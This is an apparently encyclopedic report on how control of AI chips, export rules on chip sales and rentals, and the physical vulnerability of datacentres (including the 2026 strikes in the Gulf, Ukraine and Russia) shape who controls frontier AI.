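# Control of AI chips and the physical vulnerability of datacentres as levers on who controls frontier AI

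## AI chips, datacentres and what control over them gives

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, runs on specialised computer chips. Companies install these chips by the hundred thousand in datacentres, the largest of which can use more electricity than a big city. The computing power the chips supply is called compute. Because chips and datacentres are physical, a government or company can grant, withhold, seize, switch off or destroy them. Anyone who can do this has some say in who builds and uses frontier AI. The United States and China together have most of the world's compute. Under one proposal, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), each would agree to keep its new compute where the other could disable or destroy it if the agreement failed.

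### What the chips and the buildings do

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. This specialisation makes it perform poorly on other calculations, according to *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

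Chips differ considerably in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it overstates how much useful work a chip with weak memory or networking will do.

An AI datacentre is one or more neighbouring buildings, under one owner or operator, full of AI chips and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. The largest that Epoch AI has found is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the company SpaceXAI. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts and amounts to about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* compares this with the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. In August 2026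 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the cost of the site at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts and projected $58.0 billion for 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, so the cost at its present size is presumably between the two. These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. They also go out of date fast, because by Epoch AI's count the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

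AI datacentres are used both to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The chips have to keep exchanging results throughout. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to answer a question or do a task without changing them. One copy needs few chips, but a popular model has a great many users, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that serving them all costs many times as much as training.

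Companies prefer to run inference near users, who notice delays, but they can train models almost anywhere with enough power, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Losing a training cluster delays the next model, while losing an inference cluster limits how much people can use the current one.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

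Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for governing AI through compute: outsiders can detect compute, its holder can deny it to others, inspectors can count it, and it comes from very few suppliers. They rated compute high on all four and the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) high on none. They rated algorithms low on both detection and denial.

Outsiders can reliably detect a frontier datacentre because it needs so much power and cooling. Epoch AI has no inspectors and no right of entry, yet it tracks 99 sites using satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, sometimes inferring a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Single chips are harder to detect, since a person can carry one. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end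 of 2025.

Denying others access to chips is even simpler. Two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever possesses a chip can keep everyone else off it, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. But once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can use it and nobody can withdraw it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

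Chips can be counted and their specifications measured, so two governments could write a limit into a treaty and both know what it meant. Nobody knows how to write a similarly clear limit on researchers' skill, and civil liberties protections would rightly prevent most attempts.

Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, followed by those of Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of these firms send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

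A newcomer cannot quickly replace any of these suppliers. The lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Because the suppliers are all in the United States or places friendly to it, the US can restrict the supply chain far more easily than China can. Huawei has built a separate manufacturing chain in response to American export controls, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

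### Who has the compute

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether one counts where the chips are, who owns them or who can use them. Counting by location, Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the United States about 75% for 2025 and the European Union less than 5%.

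China's share of the world's AI compute is smaller when measured by what its companies own than by what its users can reach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts everything Chinese users can reach, including compute rented through the cloud, and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the world's compute. Its range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and even the top figure would leave China well behind the United States.

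The difference is starker between individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a datacentre in Inner Mongolia that has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws up to 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. It had about 7% of the compute that Epoch AI then attributed to Colossus 2, and about 40% as much compute per megawatt.

None of these is a share of frontier AI, though. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers; a good part of it is used to recommend advertisements and videos. A country could therefore lose many chips without weakening its leading developers, or weaken them by losing just a few sites they depend on.

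### Five kinds of control

"Controlling compute" can mean at least five things, and a different party may have each of them.

The owner of the chips decides who may use them and at what price. Even leading AI developers can depend on these owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies.

The state that hosts a datacentre controls the local courts and police, and usually the power grid. Brookings warns that it may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. If the owner's country comes to depend on the site, the host state also gains leverage in any later dispute.

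Chip suppliers, and governments that license their exports, can control who gets new chips. This gives them strong leverage over anyone who wants to stay at the frontier, because chips become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Suppliers and governments have only weak control over chips that have already been delivered.

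Whoever holds the weights has the model, and needs only enough chips to run it.

Finally, someone may be able to disable the site. The operator could shut it down through software, the host could cut the power, or an enemy could attack it with drones. None of these methods requires legal title to anything. Disabling the site takes compute away from others but gives none to whoever does it.

Different parties hold different kinds of control over Microsoft's AI cluster in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft (2025) reported that US export licences had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100) there, and that new licences covered the equivalent of 60,400 more. It uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Suppose the developer of one such model also keeps a copy of the weights in the United States, as would be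 prudent. Then Microsoft owns the chips, the Emirates host them, Nvidia and its manufacturers supply them under licence from the US Commerce Department, and the developer holds the weights. Microsoft and the Emirati authorities can each disable the site. Iran probably can too, since its drones damaged three Amazon datacentre facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026.

If Washington stops the export licences, the chips already installed keep running, but the cluster slowly falls behind. If the Emirates seize the building, they get the chips, and perhaps the local copy of the weights if they can defeat its security. The United States loses computing capacity but still has the model. If Iran destroys the site, customers lose their service and Microsoft loses its investment, but the model survives in America and can run on other chips. A threat to destroy datacentres therefore gives leverage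 only if the victim is short of chips elsewhere, or is in the middle of work, such as a large training run, that it cannot easily move.

Stargate UAE is a datacentre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips, and projects that the site will reach 1,000 megawatts by early 2028 at a cost of $37.9 billion. If G42 does own the chips, they would be Emirati-owned and hosted in the UAE, and American control would depend mainly on the model weights and the supply of new chips.

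### Where the lever slips

Model weights are the obvious weak point in controlling AI through compute. A thief can take them by hacking or with an insider's help, or a developer can publish them, and each copy then runs on so little compute that nobody is likely to find it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments cannot rely on regulating the use of models alone and must also regulate their development, which requires enough compute to be detected.

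Algorithms are improving, too. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Matching a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 chips after five years if the factor is 3, but about 28 after only two years if it is 60. If this continues until one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute will probably stop being feasible.

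That argument applies to a fixed level of capability. It has less force at the frontier, because whoever has the most chips can also use the better algorithms and stay ahead. So an agreement to keep one dangerous capability from everyone should lose its effect sooner than an agreement to keep two leading states in balance. Slowing algorithmic progress by limiting chips is also hard. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps on compute would slow it dramatically, and recommended combining caps with other tools such as legal frameworks.

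The small model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B already matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A narrow model that is dangerous in one field, such as the military, may need little compute from the start.

Training a frontier model on ordinary consumer devices looks much less practical. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate from Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a US-Chinese agreement on AI, that it would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly use that many in secret.

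### The intelligence explosion

Several arguments about sabotage and MACD rely on the forecast of an intelligence explosion, which many people dispute. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that would follow if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, because better systems would do faster research and so produce still better systems. Astral Codex Ten writes that in the Plan A scenario, governments cannot miss that one is approaching by 2028 or 2029. Others doubt that the feedback loop would run so fast, and Epoch AI (2025) has pointed to the need for experiments in a debate that has relied heavily on theory.

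Whether control of compute could stop an intelligence explosion depends on what limits AI research. Automated researchers would need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. If those tests are the bottleneck, progress will depend on large datacentres, and whoever can seize or disable them can stop the explosion. If good ideas are enough, a modest stock of chips might sustain the explosion, and control of compute would fail when governments most wanted it.

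The strategic value of a datacentre also depends on how AI is expected to progress. A government that expects a rival's lead of a few months to become permanent may think a single datacentre is worth going to war over. If AI improves gradually, the datacentre's value is closer to that of a very expensive factory.

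## Export rules, cloud access and host countries as ways to grant or withhold compute

A government can keep compute from a rival without seizing or attacking a datacentre. It can forbid its companies to sell chips to the rival's companies, and it can press datacentre operators in other countries not to rent chips to them. The United States does both, and China has begun to draft its own controls. Any country that hosts a datacentre also has powers over it that the owner cannot remove.

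### American rules on selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The first rules set a performance threshold, and Nvidia quickly designed a chip, the H800, that fell just under it. BIS took about a year to ban the H800. Chinese companies stockpiled the chip in the meantime, as Swanson and Tobin reported in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it used H800s to train the model that made it widely known in January 2025.

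Since November 2023, the export rules have depended on where the buyer is based as well as where the chips are sent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to its office in Singapore.

The Biden administration tried to go much further with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence for exports to every country, sorted countries into tiers, capped how many chips many of them could receive, and controlled model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

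The Trump administration also relaxed the rules on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications, but it now judges them case by case if the chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

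The seller must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received, an American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence if a Chinese company wants the same chips outside China, so the company is more likely to get a licence for Shanghai than for Singapore.

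By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Beijing later held up many of them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese users can reach compute equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, those chips alone would have raised that total by about a fifth.

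Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but it said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. American law still permits some H200 sales, but hardly any new ones are taking place. The US government has never allowed sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China.

Congress may soon make export controls stricter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that three bills were set to be added to the annual defence bill in early December 2026. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad, and the third would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. None had passed, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

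### The rule on renting chips

Controls on sales left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips it could not buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of datacentre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, since nothing crossed a border to the customer.

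A new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, reverses this for AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a datacentre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, which would be worth about $26 million at their release price and provide one two-thousandth of the compute at Colossus 2.

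If a datacentre in Norway with 10,000 H100s rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer, the rule does not apply, because the rented chips total only 7.9 million TPP. It would apply if the developer rented 1,000. Splitting the order between two sites makes no difference if the sites share work as one system, because BIS adds them together. This closes the easiest way round the rule for training, in which the chips have to keep exchanging results. It is less effective for inference, because a company can run separate copies of a model at many small, unconnected sites.

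The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese one, the access counts as Chinese. A datacentre operator that refuses to identify its customers counts as a known violator, so suppliers have to stop selling to it. The only general exemption is for systems that recommend products or content, which account for much of Chinese internet companies' chip use.

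The rule also requires a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The biggest change is that the rule applies to chips after delivery. If a datacentre starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

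BIS may not have the authority to restrict remote access to chips. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had lobbied for a statute granting it that power, and that Congress has not passed one. Even if the courts uphold the rule, BIS has no police powers in Johor or Jakarta, though it can cut off a disobedient operator's future supply of chips. This should work well against a company that wants to stay in business for another five years, but less well against a shell company set up to serve one customer.

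### What Chinese developers would lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said datacentres in China could not make up the shortfall, and expected the next flagship model, Kimi K4, around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship from the end of 2026 into 2027.

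These are predictions, made by anonymous insiders within days of the rule taking effect. The delays also have a second cause. American developers have become better at blocking distillation (training one model on another's answers), and this had already slowed both companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the crackdown on distillation to affect the updates that companies release between flagships, and the loss of rented compute to affect the long initial training runs behind the flagships themselves. If he is right, the rule's effect will show in whether Kimi K4 is late, which nobody can know yet.

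Nvidia responded at once by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that the region already has spare computing capacity, as one would expect if Chinese tenants were leaving.

Older evidence suggests that chip shortages limit the use of Chinese models before they limit their quality. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was among the best open models when it appeared in July 2025, but it ran so slowly that the company apologised within days. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that Chinese developers publish their weights partly because foreign companies with plenty of chips can then run the models for them.

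Chinese models have stayed near the frontier despite the controls, as sceptics point out. Kimi K3 was good enough to set off a fall in American technology shares in July 2026. But Moonshot trained its models largely on rented foreign chips, and the White House alleged that it had used Nvidia chips improperly for K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. K3 is therefore good evidence that the old controls leaked, but little evidence of what a Chinese developer could do under controls that did not leak.

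### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that keeping American chips out of China hands the market to Chinese chipmakers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Once it has rewritten the software, it will keep buying from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Z.AI has also been working with Huawei.

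The H200 episode counts against the strongest version of this argument. When Washington offered chips better than any China could make in quantity, Beijing kept most of them out and told technology companies to buy domestic ones. Security may have been part of the motive. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its 25% cut. China now seems set on building its own industry whether or not Americans will sell to it. The 2022 controls may well have helped persuade it to do so, but it did not change course when they were lifted in 2026.

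Chinese chipmakers still produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If both happen, the value of the controls depends on when the United States needs the lead. The controls make more sense to someone who expects an intelligence explosion by 2029 than to someone who expects AI's effects to build gradually over thirty years.

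### China's own controls

China cannot withhold chips in the same way, because hardly anyone outside China depends on Chinese AI chips. Its draft export controls of 16 October 2026 therefore mostly cover know-how. They list 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to serve foreign users through a website or an app. Anything already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

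Washington dropped its export control on model weights in November, a month after Beijing proposed rules that would cover the weights of some models. Weights are much harder to keep inside a country than chips, and because the Chinese draft exempts whatever is already public, it would not constrain developers who publish nearly everything. The draft would matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

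China can also refuse imports, as it did with the H200s, and it can retaliate in other fields. Its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the American rule on renting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Smuggling, and checking where a chip is

Export controls also fail when someone ships chips to a permitted country and then on to a restricted one. Mint valued the banned chips that entered China between April and July 2025 at $1 billion, enough to buy about 30,000 H100s at their release price, or fewer at smugglers' prices. In the best-known case, Megaspeed, a Singapore datacentre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted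 them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

An inspector can count the chips in a building, but there are far more buildings than inspectors. A cheaper method is to time a chip's reply to a message, which limits how far away the chip can be. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away.

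Real replies are slower, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign. This only makes the estimate looser. A cheat can add delay and so appear to be further away than it is, but it cannot make a signal arrive early and appear to be nearer. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore and cannot pass for a local one. (A careful inspector would allow for radio links, in which signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so that a 1 millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 150 km.)

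Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip signal time. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show which of two neighbouring buildings a chip is in or which side of a nearby border it is on.

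The method needs landmarks close to every datacentre, and it relies on the secret key. Someone who copied the key out of a chip could leave another device near the landmark to respond in the chip's place. A chip that never responds is suspicious, but it still works unless the maker has designed it to need regular permission to run. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Chips in Johor rented to a Chinese company would pass every check, so BIS needed a separate rule about customers.

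Nvidia and other companies used to call chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, under heavy pressure from Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require tracking. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which combines signal delay with data from the servers. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has named no penalties. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, probably no more than a few per cent of Nvidia's AI chips in use. It will also miss the chips that smugglers have already moved, because their owners are unlikely to install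 it.

### What a host state can do

A host state can inspect a datacentre, tax it, cut off its power or seize it. None of this needs special technology.

Inspection is the mildest of these powers, and it can help the country that supplied the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that datacentres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures would show whether chips recorded as imported were drawing any electricity. Malaysia has a reason to require disclosure because the American rule threatens measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

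A host country can cut a datacentre's power quickly and restore it later, which makes this useful in a dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt datacentre with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If revenue rises in proportion to size, cutting power to a 1,000-megawatt site could cost its owner about $2 billion a month. The host could get some of the same effect with less open confrontation by imposing a new tax or a long safety review.

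A host country that seizes a datacentre gets the chips inside it. The owner can respond from afar, especially if it has warning, by deleting the weights or keeping them encrypted, moving its customers to other datacentres, locking the new operators out of its software and withholding spare parts. Its government can also refuse export licences for the next generation of chips. But the owner cannot get the seized chips back, and a competent host could probably put many of them to work again.

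A host country that wants to stay near the frontier has good reason not to seize the chips on its territory, because they would soon be outdated and its suppliers would not sell it more. That reason is weaker if the host can buy from someone else, or if it believes the next two years will decide who controls frontier AI.

### Whether to build abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, modelled the lifetime returns of a 100-megawatt datacentre in ten countries and found that speed mattered most. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, compared with $441 million if its electricity price doubled. The chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the expense, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

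| Country | Months from approval to running chips |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The Emirates ranked first for returns and the United States second. But the difference in speed is only two months, which by the model's figures is worth about 1% of a site's lifetime value. The ranking also leaves out the war with Iran. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues added six months of delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the Emirates fell 1.7% behind the United States. In a longer war they fell to sixth place, 7.8% behind. These losses are modest for an investor, but they should matter much more to a government that might lose the compute in the middle of a crisis.

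Brookings starts from that government's point of view. It argues that ordinary commercial decisions don't account for risks to national security, and that no promise from a host country can guarantee a site's physical safety. It also compares dependence on foreign datacentres to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, because if training clusters that take years to replace were concentrated in one region, the United States might become committed to defending it. Brookings aims to sort out which work can safely go where, and does not conclude that American companies should stay at home.

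The Carnegie paper recommends that democracies pool their land, power and capital and build datacentres in one another's countries. This would reduce the risk of seizure by a hostile host. But even close allies have their own laws on access to data, as Brookings notes, and building there is often slow. Germany, for example, is a very safe place for an American datacentre but the slowest of the ten countries to build one in.

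Training frontier models is the work that most needs protection, and it is also the easiest to keep at home because it doesn't need to be near users. American companies would train models in the Gulf mainly because they couldn't get enough electricity or permits in America.

American datacentre developers may well run out of permits. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against datacentres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Some counties already have moratoriums on new datacentres, and a few state legislatures are considering statewide ones. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution, and they have little reason to weigh these against American leverage over the Emirates, though their votes affect that leverage. In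 the Carnegie model, one more year of delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

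## What the attacks of 2026 showed about the vulnerability of datacentres

Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf were the first commercial ones that any country deliberately attacked in a war. Russia had fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government datacentres in 2022, but such attacks stayed rare until 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) gives a cautious count of 27 by 17 October. The best-documented cases come from the wars in Iran and Ukraine. None of them involved a site that trains frontier AI, so they show more about how fragile the buildings are than about what an attack would do to a frontier project.

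### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third AWS datacentre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, though Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* notes that Iran may not have been aiming at it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks.

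AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out the fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). One site lost 14 racks of servers and others suffered damage, according to internal reports cited in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The site's cooling also failed.

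Amazon had planned for the loss of a datacentre by dividing each cloud region into availability zones, groups of datacentres that back one another up. If each of two zones has a 1% chance of failing by accident in a given month, and the accidents are independent, both will fail in the same month only once in 10,000 months on average. The failures are not independent when an attacker targets both zones. The March strikes impaired two of the three Emirati zones at once, which Amazon had not planned for. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans.

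On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and G42, which probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. They accused American technology and AI firms of helping to select people for assassination in Iran. Business Standard's *IRGC threatens to strike Google, Apple, Meta offices over alleged espionage* reports that they also told everyone within a kilometre of the companies' premises to leave. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists the 18 companies. Amazon is not among them, although some later accounts include it.

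Iran kept attacking Amazon anyway. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and that month Amazon lost a second zone there, which took the whole region offline. On 21 July Iran hit Bahrain again, this time with missiles, citing Amazon's work for American military intelligence. The United States struck an Iranian datacentre in return, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

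On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the three Emirati zones. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the company said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS is still repairing the other Emirati zones and says it will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

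### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia struck at least half a dozen Ukrainian datacentres and telecoms sites in September 2026, most of them in Kyiv, and hit a datacentre in Dnipro in a drone strike on 2 December. The Russian defence ministry has justified each attack by saying that the sites processed intelligence or carried internet traffic for Ukraine's armed forces (CNews, *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ*, 2026).

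Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business, and then against Sberbank, the country's biggest bank.

| Date | Site | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; the whole site stopped |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga region | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | The whole site stopped; parts of the city lost power |
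| 14 October | Sberbank, Saratov region | Site under construction; Sberbank reported no effect on its operations |

President Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation, calling them a "mirror-like" response to Russia's, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented the Sberbank strike as an attack on Russian AI, and that may also have been part of the purpose.

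Yandex recovered much faster than Amazon. Its advertising service was largely working again by 20 October, and by 23 October the company had restored access to about 90% of cloud customers' data, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). By the end of the month all its services were available again, though some still lacked features. The company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026).

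### Service, data, chips and AI capability

A strike on a datacentre can cause the loss of service, data, chips or AI capability. The evidence is strongest for loss of service, weaker for data, weaker still for chips, and weakest for AI capability.

The attacks clearly disrupted services. Emirati banks had outages in March. The Vladimir strike alone disrupted more than 80 Yandex services, along with banking apps and shop chains that depended on them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

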